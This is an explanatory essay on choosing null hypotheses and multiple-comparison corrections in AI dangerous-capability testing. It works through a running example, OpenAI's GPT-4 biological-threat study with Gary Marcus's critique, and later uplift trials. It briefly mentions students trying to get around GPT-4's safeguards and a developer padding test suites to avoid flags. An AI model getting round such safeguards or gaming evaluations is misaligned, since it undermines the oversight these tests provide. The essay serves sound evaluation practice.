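# Choosing the Null Hypothesis in Dangerous-Capability Tests When Many Tests Are Run

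## The decision, its two errors and the null hypothesis

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that would help someone cause very serious harm, such as guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during training and before release, and outside specialists also run them. The results are used to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. Flagging a model means declaring it at or above the threshold, and clearing it means declaring it below.

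The decision can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the evaluator treats a model as at or above the threshold when it is below, and the developer then adds unnecessary safeguards or delays. In a miss, the evaluator treats a model as below the threshold when it is at or above, and a dangerous model goes into use with too little protection. No test of finite length can rule out both errors. Statisticians handle this by starting from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and checking whether the data are strong enough to reject it. An evaluator can start by assuming either that the model is below the threshold or that it is at or above it. That choice determines which error the test keeps rare, and it matters more when evaluators run dozens of tests.

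### What a threshold triggers, and why the tests are many

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common kinds of dangerous-capability test. Evaluators may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model judged safe enough to release. They may test for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. Or they may simulate part of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

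Developers write down in advance what they will do after a positive result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the first model that the company placed at Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document reporting the company's tests of the model, uses the threshold CB-1 for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. For models that it treats as having reached CB-1, Anthropic's protections include real-time filters on conversations and tighter security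 against theft.

One model can face many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. Within biology, it has one set for the High threshold and another for the Critical threshold. Each area also has several measures. For chemical and biological risk alone, Anthropic combined attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, a planning exercise with teams of biologists, and five automated evaluations. It also tested several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), including one without the safety training that makes a model refuse, because refusals can make a capable model look weak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar approach by outside testers, who examined a single checkpoint under different safeguard settings.

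Trying several ways of prompting a model also increases the number of tests. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, can change a score greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A careful evaluator therefore tries more than one method, and each method yields another score to judge. Ten capability areas, three prompting methods and four checkpoints already make 120 tests.

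### A running example

Suppose an evaluator tests one model in ten capability areas, with 100 statistically independent tasks in each. The threshold in every area is a success rate of 50%. In each area, the model has a true success rate, which is the share of tasks it would solve if given an endless supply of them, but the evaluator sees only its score on 100.

Scores vary around the true rate by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that variation and equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For a model exactly at the threshold, it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. All figures in the example use the normal approximation, which replaces the exact (binomial) distribution of the number of successes with a smooth bell curve, so the binomial values differ slightly.

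Real thresholds are usually stated in words, such as whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and someone has to decide what score amounts to that. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 passed CB-1 and "conservatively" treated it as though it had. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the tests of a later Anthropic model, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that such judgements come down to "vibes" and that readers need to know what higher number would have led to the opposite decision. The running example assumes that somebody has set that number. It also takes the success rate under the evaluator's own prompting as the quantity of interest, although Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a rate is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

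### The terms for one test

Take a single area, cybersecurity. The *null hypothesis* is the starting assumption that the data must overturn; here, let it be that the model's true success rate is below 50%. The *significance level*, or alpha, is the cap on the chance of rejecting the null when it is true, and by convention it is 5%. To respect that cap, the evaluator must flag the model only if its score exceeds 58.2%. That figure is 50% plus 1.645 standard errors, because a normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its mean 5% of the time. (With whole tasks this means 59 successes or more, for which the exact binomial chance is 4.4%.)

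Now suppose the model solves 57 tasks. The *p-value* is the chance of a result at least this far from the null if the null were true. Here it is 8%, calculated at the edge of the null, a true success rate of 50%. Because the p-value is more than 5%, the evaluator does not reject the null and does not flag the model, even though the best single estimate of its success rate, 57%, is above the threshold. A *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. The 95% interval for this score runs from about 47% to 67%, so the data are compatible with a model somewhat below the threshold and with one far above it.

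*Power* is the chance of rejecting the null when a stated alternative is true. If the true success rate is 60%, the score exceeds 58.2% in 64% of tests, so the power is 64% and the chance of a miss is 36%. Power depends on the alternative, and is 26% if the true rate is 55% and 92% if it is 65%.

### The terms for many tests

A *family* is the set of tests whose errors the evaluator controls together, which in the example is all ten tests. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of rejecting at least one true null in the family. If the model's true rate is just below 50% in all ten areas, and the evaluator tests each at 5%, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 15 uncorrected comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is above 50%, according to *Comparing multiple comparisons* (Midway, Robertson and colleagues, 2020), a guide for ecologists.

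The *Bonferroni correction* means testing each of *m* hypotheses at alpha divided by *m*. With ten areas and an alpha of 5%, the evaluator tests each area at 0.5%, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the ten results depend on one another. The method is simple and very common. Midway and colleagues counted 41,561 reported uses of 17 procedures for multiple comparisons in ecology, and half were Bonferroni corrections. They also note that lowering alpha makes a test more likely to fail to reject a false null hypothesis.

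A looser standard allows some wrong rejections but limits the *false discovery rate*, their expected share of all rejections. At a rate of 5%, one rejection in twenty is wrong on average.

### One cut-off, two descriptions

In every test in the example, the evaluator flags the model if its score is above a cut-off. This rule doesn't include a null hypothesis. The null matters only for describing the rule or choosing the cut-off, and any cut-off is compatible with either null. In the table, the below-threshold null is that the model is below 50%, and the above-threshold null is that it is at 50% or more.

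| Evaluator flags if the score exceeds | Significance level with the below-threshold null | Significance level with the above-threshold null | Chance of missing a model at 60% | Chance of a false alarm for a model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.2% | 5% | 95% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 41.8% | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | 36% |

An evaluator who flags scores above 58.2% is running a conventional test of the below-threshold null, and also a test of the above-threshold null at a significance level of 95%. The two tests give the same verdict on every possible score, though hardly anyone would propose starting from the assumption that a model is dangerous and then accepting a 95% chance of wrongly rejecting that assumption.

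Even if the null only relabels a cut-off, its direction matters because evaluators ordinarily cap one error at 5% without limiting the other, so the choice of null determines the cut-off. The below-threshold null caps false alarms, which puts the cut-off at 58.2%, while the reversed null caps misses and lowers the cut-off to 41.8%.

A model exactly at the threshold by definition calls for stronger safeguards. With a below-threshold null at a 5% significance level, the test fails to flag this model 95% of the time. The significance level sets that rate, so a larger sample doesn't change it. Using 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would lower the cut-off from 58.2% to 50.8%, but the test would still miss the model 95% of the time. Extra tasks help only with models some way above the threshold. For a model at 60%, going from 100 tasks to 400 raises the power from 64% to 99%.

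Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true, so a careful evaluator would report a score of 57% as inconclusive. But the developer still has to release the model or hold it back. If the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, an inconclusive result has the same practical effect as a clearance unless the test plan specifies a different response.

### Neyman's rule

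Jerzy Neyman, who with Egon Pearson built much of the theory of hypothesis testing in the 1930s, based the choice of null on which of the two possible errors is more important to avoid. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he notes that the errors may differ in practical importance. The tester first decides which is more important to avoid, and Neyman calls that one the "error of the first kind". The null, which he calls "the hypothesis tested", is the hypothesis the tester would wrongly reject by making that error. The tester then limits the probability of that error to an acceptably low level, alpha, and chooses the test with the greatest power among those that meet this limit.

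Neyman's example is a possibly carcinogenic chemical that a company wants to sell as a food additive or cosmetic. Experimenters expose some mice to it, keep others as controls, and count the deaths from cancer in each group. The manufacturer and the prospective user may choose different nulls for this same experiment. For the manufacturer, Neyman writes, the worse error may be to declare a harmless chemical carcinogenic, so the manufacturer's null may well be that the chemical is not carcinogenic. For the prospective user, the null is "unambiguously" that the chemical is carcinogenic, and the user will want a very small chance of wrongly rejecting it.

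Common usage has since reversed the order, so the choice of null now determines which error is called type I. Midway and colleagues, like most textbooks, define a type I error as the rejection of a true null, whatever the null is, and treat 5% as a conventional limit on its probability. A researcher who takes "no effect" as the null out of habit has ranked the two errors without thinking about them. In capability testing, "the model lacks the dangerous capability" looks much like "no effect", so the habit carries over easily.

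Neyman was just as insistent about the second kind of error, which alpha does not cap. Lowering alpha lowers power, and he describes as "not worth performing" a design with an alpha of 0.01 and a power of only 0.02 against an error that matters. His remedies are to change the design, find a more powerful test, collect more observations, or raise alpha. He also rejected the objection that error rates mean something only when one repeats the same test many times. Over a long run of different tests, the frequency of first-kind errors comes close to the average of the alphas that the testers chose. An evaluator who tests virology, then cybersecurity, then AI research can therefore still read a significance level as an error rate, but only for cases in which the null is true.

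Under the rule, a developer who most wants to avoid needless delay has a reason to start from the below-threshold null. Anyone who judges a miss to be worse should start from the above-threshold null, so that the evaluator has to show that the model is below the threshold. Neyman called the ranking of errors subjective, and his theory offers no way to settle a disagreement about it between the manufacturer and the user. The ranking also doesn't determine alpha, which depends on how much worse one error is than the other and therefore requires an estimate of how bad each would be.

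## How corrections raise the miss rate when the null is "below the threshold"

Suppose an evaluator uses the below-threshold null in all ten areas of the running example, and the model is dangerous only in cybersecurity, where its true success rate is 60%. Without a correction, the cut-off is 58.2% and the evaluator misses the danger 36% of the time. With the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator tests each area at the 0.5% level, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 2.576 standard errors above 50%, or 62.9%. The evaluator now flags the model only when it scores about three points or more above its true rate, and so misses the danger 72% of the time, twice as often as before, with the same model and the same 100 cybersecurity tasks.

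The table gives the chance of a miss in a single area for other true rates. The last column corrects for all 120 tests that result when the evaluator also varies the prompting method and the checkpoint.

| True success rate in the area | No correction (cut-off 58.2%) | Bonferroni over 10 tests (cut-off 62.9%) | Bonferroni over 120 tests (cut-off 66.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 74% | 94% | 99% |
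| 60% | 36% | 72% | 91% |
| 65% | 8% | 33% | 64% |
| 70% | under 1% | 6% | 24% |

A more thorough evaluator can therefore miss more danger, because adding a test in a new area makes danger harder to flag in all the old ones. A developer who wanted fewer flags could add tests in areas where the model is obviously weak.

Evaluators can offset the correction by collecting more data. To bring the miss rate for a 60% model back down to 36%, they would need about 215 tasks in each of the ten areas instead of 100. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) includes a similar calculation for a method for finding unintended changes in a model's behaviour. For one effect size, the sample needed for 80% power rises from 144 to 412 when the significance level falls from 5% to 0.037%. Sometimes the loss of power is too large to offset. *Inter-Agent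 Influence* (2026), an evaluation of persuasion, deception and coercion by AI models, divides its results into 216 cells. With a Bonferroni correction over all of them, no effect smaller than 40 percentage points would reach 80% power in a single cell. The study therefore relies on pooled results, with families of 12 and 3 tests.

### What the correction protects against

Evaluators have a good reason to correct. If they wrongly flagged 40% of the models that are just below the threshold in all ten areas, instead of 5%, they would cause expensive delays, and developers would learn to ignore the flags.

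However, this protection matters mainly for models that are a few points below the threshold in many areas at once. If the true rate is 45% in every area, the uncorrected tests produce a false flag only about 4% of the time, and at 40% they do so about 0.1% of the time. Extra safeguards are probably least wasteful for models just below the threshold, because slightly better prompting could take them above it.

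*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends strict correction for companies that run many experiments on their products, where roughly 70% of the changes tested have no effect and each false positive is costly. It uses a simple loss function that assigns one loss to each false positive and another to each false negative. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the stricter the test should be. Someone who thinks that missing a dangerous capability is worse than a false alarm can use the same function to argue for a looser test. A later section works out the ratio of losses that a Bonferroni cut-off implies.

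### One dangerous area or many

The correction does more harm when fewer areas are dangerous. Suppose the true rate is 60% in all ten areas. Each corrected test misses 72% of the time, but the chance that all ten miss is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, so the evaluator raises at least one flag 96% of the time. That chance falls to 80% if five areas are dangerous and the rest are very safe, to 48% if two are dangerous, and to 28% if only one is.

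If a single flag is enough to stop a release, the corrected tests work well when danger is widespread. They work much worse if the developer adds safeguards only in the flagged areas. With all ten areas at 60%, the evaluator flags fewer than three on average, and the developer releases the model without extra protection in the rest.

A model that is stronger overall tends to improve in many areas together, which makes widespread danger plausible. But sometimes the danger is confined to one area. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could get from public sources. The 527 non-expert participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only the internet.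 Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. Only the radiological plans met the study's criteria for material uplift.

### Why Holm's method and false-discovery-rate control help little

An evaluator might try to solve this problem with a less strict correction than Bonferroni, such as Holm's method, which also caps the family-wise error rate but raises the significance level at each step. The evaluator ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, the next with 5%/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its significance level.

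Suppose the model solves 61 of the 100 cybersecurity tasks and scores around 40 in the other nine areas. The p-value for cybersecurity is 1.4%, low enough to flag the model if this were the only test. But it is the smallest of the ten p-values, so under Holm's method it has to be below 0.5%, the same limit as under Bonferroni. It is not, so the procedure stops without flagging any area. Holm's looser limits apply only after the evaluator has flagged another area.

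Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, found the same pattern in simulated medical trials with up to four outcomes. Holm and Bonferroni were equally likely to detect at least one real effect, because both apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value. Holm was more likely to detect any given effect only when several effects were real. With four real and independent effects, the chance of detecting any given one was 80.5% without a correction, 62.3% with Bonferroni and 73.2% with Holm.

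Controlling the false discovery rate seems more promising, since it tolerates some wrong rejections. Geneticists and other biologists use it because they test so many things at once. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* gives the example of 20,000 variables tested at 5%, which would yield 1,000 false positives on average if none had a real association. With ten tests, the standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the second smallest with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and rejects that null and all those with smaller p-values.

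A p-value of 1.4% in cybersecurity would be enough under this procedure only if at least two other areas also had small p-values. If the other nine areas are safe, this almost never happens. Even if all nine are just below the threshold, so that chance sometimes produces a small p-value, the procedure raises the probability of catching the one dangerous area only from about 28% to 29%. When only one or two rejections are likely, one mistake would be a large share of them, so the procedure has to be nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

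Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure helps much more if danger is widespread. With all ten areas at 60%, the evaluator would flag about five on average, compared with fewer than three under Bonferroni. *A new multitest correction (SGoF) that increases its statistical power* reports a similar pattern in simulations of 100 tests. When 5 effects were real, a sequential version of Bonferroni found 1.05 of them on average and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure found 1.36. When 20 were real, they found 3.76 and 8.13.

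AI evaluations yield similar results. In simulations of binary scores (each answer right or wrong), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports an average power of 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 26.0% with Benjamini-Hochberg. Even with Benjamini-Hochberg, the loosest of the three, an evaluator would miss about three-quarters of the real effects.

When tests are few, there is also a case for family-wise methods over the looser ones. Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018) recommend them in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate* because they reject fewer true nulls. In capability testing with a below-threshold null, this means fewer false alarms for safe models.

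### What correlated tests change

So far the ten results have been independent, but in practice many results are not. Different prompting methods often use the same tasks, and successive checkpoints come from the same training run, so a set of tasks that happens to suit the model can raise several scores together.

The extreme case is ten tests that are the same test repeated. A Bonferroni evaluator would still use a level of 0.5%, although a level of 5% would be enough to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. The stricter level would double the miss rate for a 60% model and gain almost nothing. Running ten tests would also be no more likely to catch widespread danger than running one. With all ten at 60%, the chance of at least one flag would be 28%, because the tests would either all flag the model or all miss it.

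Real tests lie between the two extremes. In Vickerstaff and colleagues' simulated trials, correlation between outcomes hardly changed Bonferroni's power to detect any particular effect, but it lowered the chance of detecting at least one. For four small effects of equal size, a 90% chance of detecting at least one required 325 participants in each of the two groups when the correlation was 0.2, and 529 when it was 0.8.

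An evaluator who can estimate the correlation can recover some of the lost power, either by simulating the whole set of results under the null to see how small the smallest p-value usually is, or by dividing alpha by the effective number of independent tests. As Brinster and colleagues explain, geneticists often divide 5% by one million for people of European ancestry, even when they test several million genetic variants, because neighbouring variants carry much the same information. In the running example, if extra prompts and checkpoints add little independent information, the right divisor may be nearer to 10 than to 120, and the cut-off nearer to 62.9% than to 66.7%. But this removes only the excess correction, and the miss rate for one dangerous area would still be about 72%.

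Positive correlation between tests is usually harmless for Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, the procedure works when tests are independent or positively related, and other versions cover any form of dependence. One of these, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, is stricter, so it would flag even less.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats

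The best-known dispute over correction in capability testing began on January 31, 2024, when OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test of whether a model gave people more access to dangerous biological information than the internet already did.

The study's 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, then its leading model. The biologists with model access used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version. Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition,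 magnification, formulation and release. Expert graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on a ten-point scale, without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI also measured how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 points for students. OpenAI found no clear benefit on the other three measures.

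OpenAI judged these differences with one-sided t-tests, which compare the means of two groups and look for a difference in one direction only. The null was that GPT-4 gave no improvement. This is a below-threshold null if any improvement counts as crossing the threshold, although OpenAI had not decided how much improvement would be dangerous. The company ran the tests for every metric, task and group, applied a Bonferroni correction and found no statistically significant differences. Rank-based tests also found none. OpenAI wrote in the opening summary that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was not large enough to be conclusive.

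According to a footnote, however, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The company did not give the p-value there or specify whether it meant the difference for the experts, the students or both.

OpenAI also wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas false negatives are "potentially much more costly" in evaluations of model risk. It acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It had kept the number of participants low partly for safety, because everyone who took part learned more about creating biological threats.

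### How much power the correction cost

OpenAI did not say what number it divided alpha by. If it counted every combination of five metrics, five tasks and two groups, the divisor was 50 and the significance level for each test was 0.1%.

Each comparison had about 25 people per arm. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally considered a large effect. (The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people, so this is not the same as 0.8 points on OpenAI's scale.) The standard error of the difference between two groups of 25 is √(2/25), or 0.283 standard deviations, so the expected difference is 0.8/0.283, or 2.83 standard errors. A one-sided test requires a difference of 1.645 standard errors at the 5% level and 3.09 at the 0.1% level.

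At the 5% level, the power is about 88%. At 0.1% it is about 40%, so OpenAI would have missed a large effect on a given task more often than it found one. These figures use the normal approximation, and the exact t-test gives 87% and 34%. Dividing the 5% level by 10 instead of 50 would have given an approximate power of 60%. To get back to 88% at the 0.1% level, OpenAI would have needed about 57 people per arm, which would have more than doubled the number of people exposed to the material.

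### Marcus's objection

The early response to the study was mostly relief. In a Semafor news report, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, Anders (2024) called the result "good news, sort of". A LessWrong forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the data showed nearly the opposite. The Bonferroni correction, he wrote, is for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one happens to work. He thought OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and should have combined the accuracy scores and run one test. The LessWrong author later added a note about his criticism.

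Marcus was right that accuracy was the natural main outcome, since the study was about access to correct information. Choosing it in advance would have removed the need to correct for testing other metrics, such as time taken. He was also right that 25 people per arm is too few to show that a model is safe, with or without the correction.

Combining the scores would also have helped even without a Bonferroni correction, because averaging five tasks cancels some of the noise in each. Suppose GPT-4 raised every expert's accuracy by half a standard deviation on each task, and the correlation between a person's scores on any two tasks was 0.3. With 25 people per arm, a test of one task would have 55% power at the 5% level and 9% at the 0.1% level. A test of the average would have 85% power at the 5% level. Part of the gap between OpenAI's main result and its footnote may therefore come from testing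 the five tasks separately.

The main weakness in Marcus's position is that he chose total accuracy after OpenAI had published the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, follows Gelman and Loken in calling this problem the "garden of forking paths". When analysts pick the metric after seeing the data, they have in effect run more tests than they report. OpenAI could have calculated a total for each of five metrics in each of two groups, giving ten possible headline results. The running example has the same number of areas, so the risk of a false positive is the same if the results are independent. Vickerstaff, Ambler and Omar (2020), in *A comparison of methods for analysing multiple outcome measures*, accept that a combined outcome avoids the need for correction, but say that researchers must specify it before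 the trial starts. They also warn that combining outcomes can greatly reduce power when the effects point in different directions.

A correction over those ten totals would have been a reasonable compromise and would have required a p-value below 0.5%. OpenAI's footnote shows only that the p-value was below 5%, so we can't tell whether the result would have passed.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach 8 out of 10 on each of the five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group included a few stronger biologists by chance, they would tend to raise its scores on every task, so the five results are not independent. He also noted that four experts with GPT-4 succeeded at the formulation task, compared with one without it. Fisher's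 exact test, a standard test for such small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 17%, so this difference would not have been significant even without a correction.

The student result gives his case little support either. An increase of 0.25 points is small, and students are closer than experts to the novices who worry many developers most. But the standard GPT-4's safeguards may have held students back. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of expert conversations, and OpenAI observed students spending time trying to get around the safeguards. Their result is therefore little evidence of what the model could do without safeguards.

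On balance, Marcus showed that the study was poor evidence of safety, but not that GPT-4 was dangerous. A significant result would have meant that the model helped experts somewhat, and neither he nor OpenAI knew how much help would matter. The more lasting problem is that OpenAI thought misses could be much worse than false alarms, yet used a null and a correction that both protected against false alarms.

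### Corrections in later studies

Later accounts of the result left out some of its context. Walsh (2024) described the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that the study was not conclusive, but stated that the results would have been significant without the correction. In the footnote, this applied only to total accuracy. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the study as finding "at most a mild, non-significant uplift" without mentioning the correction. Gupta and colleagues are more precise, listing the result as not significant after correction.

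OpenAI soon reported this kind of test differently. For its next major model, it again randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet or get help from the model, and it added a separate group that used the research version without refusals. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the share of each group that passed and does not discuss significance when describing the test. This avoids the Bonferroni problem but gives readers no rule for deciding when a difference is large enough to act on.

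Amazon's study had a strict rule of this kind. The model counted as providing material uplift in a domain only if at least one measure of plan quality improved by at least 10% of its range and the improvement was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The improvement also had to appear in two comparisons: one between people who planned with the model from the start and people who planned without it, and another between people's original plans and the versions they revised with the model's help.

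Requiring both comparisons to succeed lowers the chance of a false alarm, but it also lowers power. If each comparison had 60% power and the two were independent, both would succeed only 36% of the time. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but the study did not find material uplift overall. Gupta and colleagues argue that the strict rule gives confidence that an observed uplift is not statistical noise. That is a good reason to trust the radiological finding, but a much weaker reason to trust the three negative ones.

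Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They say that strict corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks", and the European drug regulator has the same concern about side effects in clinical trials. They recommend lenient corrections, and enough participants for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. For an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, that would require about 34 people per arm at the 5% level and 70 at the 0.1% level. They also want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values. This would have made the dispute over GPT-4 easier to resolve, but the test plan still has to specify in advance which p-value triggers a response, so that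 a developer knows what to do when only the uncorrected one is significant.

Treating a failure to reject the null as evidence for it is a mistake even without a correction. The AI company Reflection ran a trial to see whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, that the sample was small and that one participant was a significant outlier. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A nonsignificant result from so small a trial cannot support that conclusion, because the trial could easily have produced the same result if one of the models had helped a great deal.

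## Reversing the null: showing that a capability is below the threshold

An evaluator can learn something about danger even from a trial that finds no significant difference, because the confidence interval shows which effects the data make implausible and which remain plausible. The largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices is a good test of how much a null result can rule out.

### What a null result excludes

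In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus).

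Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three. The null hypothesis was that AI gave no improvement, and the p-value was 76%. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion by novices, but they also found signs of a modest benefit, such as faster progress through the intermediate steps.

The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. An evaluator can also use these data to test nulls that assume danger. The evaluator can reject the null that AI at least triples the completion rate (p-value about 1.4%), but not the null that AI at least doubles it (p-value about 7%). So the trial is evidence of safety only for someone who thinks a doubling would be tolerable.

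The individual tasks give a mixed picture.

| Outcome | Ratio of success rates, AI to internet (95% interval) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
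| RNA quantification | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is significant at the 5% level, but for virus production even a tripling remains possible. For cell culture, the conclusion depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. The interval excludes a doubling, mostly because 55% of the internet group succeeded, which left little room to double. But it allows a rise of 28 percentage points, which many people would call large. Whoever sets the threshold for an uplift study therefore has to say which measure it uses.

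The intervals are wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because models and users keep improving.

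Smaller studies rule out even less. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND trial of biological attack planning that found no significant difference (p = 0.64) but had only 15 teams in total.

### The reversed test

An evaluator can require evidence of safety by taking as the null hypothesis that the capability is above the threshold. In the running example, the evaluator clears an area only if the test rejects this null at the 5% level. Equivalently, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which is the highest true rate that the test does not reject, must be below 50%.

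With 100 tasks, the 41.8% cut-off means that the evaluator clears a model only if it solves 41 or fewer. The exact upper bound is 49.7% for 41 successes and 50.7% for 42. A model that solves 45 tasks has a best estimate below the threshold, but its upper bound is about 54%, so the evaluator does not clear it.

Reversing the null also changes who loses from a weak test. A developer who runs fewer tasks is less likely to have a dangerous model flagged under a below-threshold null, but less likely to have a safe model cleared under the reversed null. Four tasks could never be enough to clear a model, because a model exactly at the threshold would fail all four about 6% of the time.

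Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, formalise the problem as a one-sided test that the true rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests, which avoid the normal approximation, and power curves for any number of trials. They apply these tools to published evaluations and find that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

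For independent tasks with the same success rate, an evaluator can't do better than count the successes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that, among all procedures with the same maximum number of trials and the same cap on wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, a test based on a low count has the greatest power at every rate below the threshold. (Strictly, the proof is for a version that uses a random draw at the cut-off to meet the cap exactly.)

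The same approach works for uplift studies. Amazon's rule required a significant improvement of at least 10% of a measure's range. One way to reverse it would be to clear a domain only if the upper confidence bound on the improvement was below 10% of the range for every measure. An inconclusive result would then no longer count in the model's favour.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Medical statisticians have long used a test of this kind, the *non-inferiority test*. Its null is that a new treatment is worse than the existing one by at least a stated limit, and the researcher has to show that it is not. The reversed capability test has the same form, with 50% as the limit and a higher success rate as the worse outcome.

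An *equivalence test* checks whether a difference lies between a lower and an upper limit. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above the lower limit and one to show that it is below the upper limit, and claims equivalence only if both succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits, since a 90% interval leaves 5% on either side.

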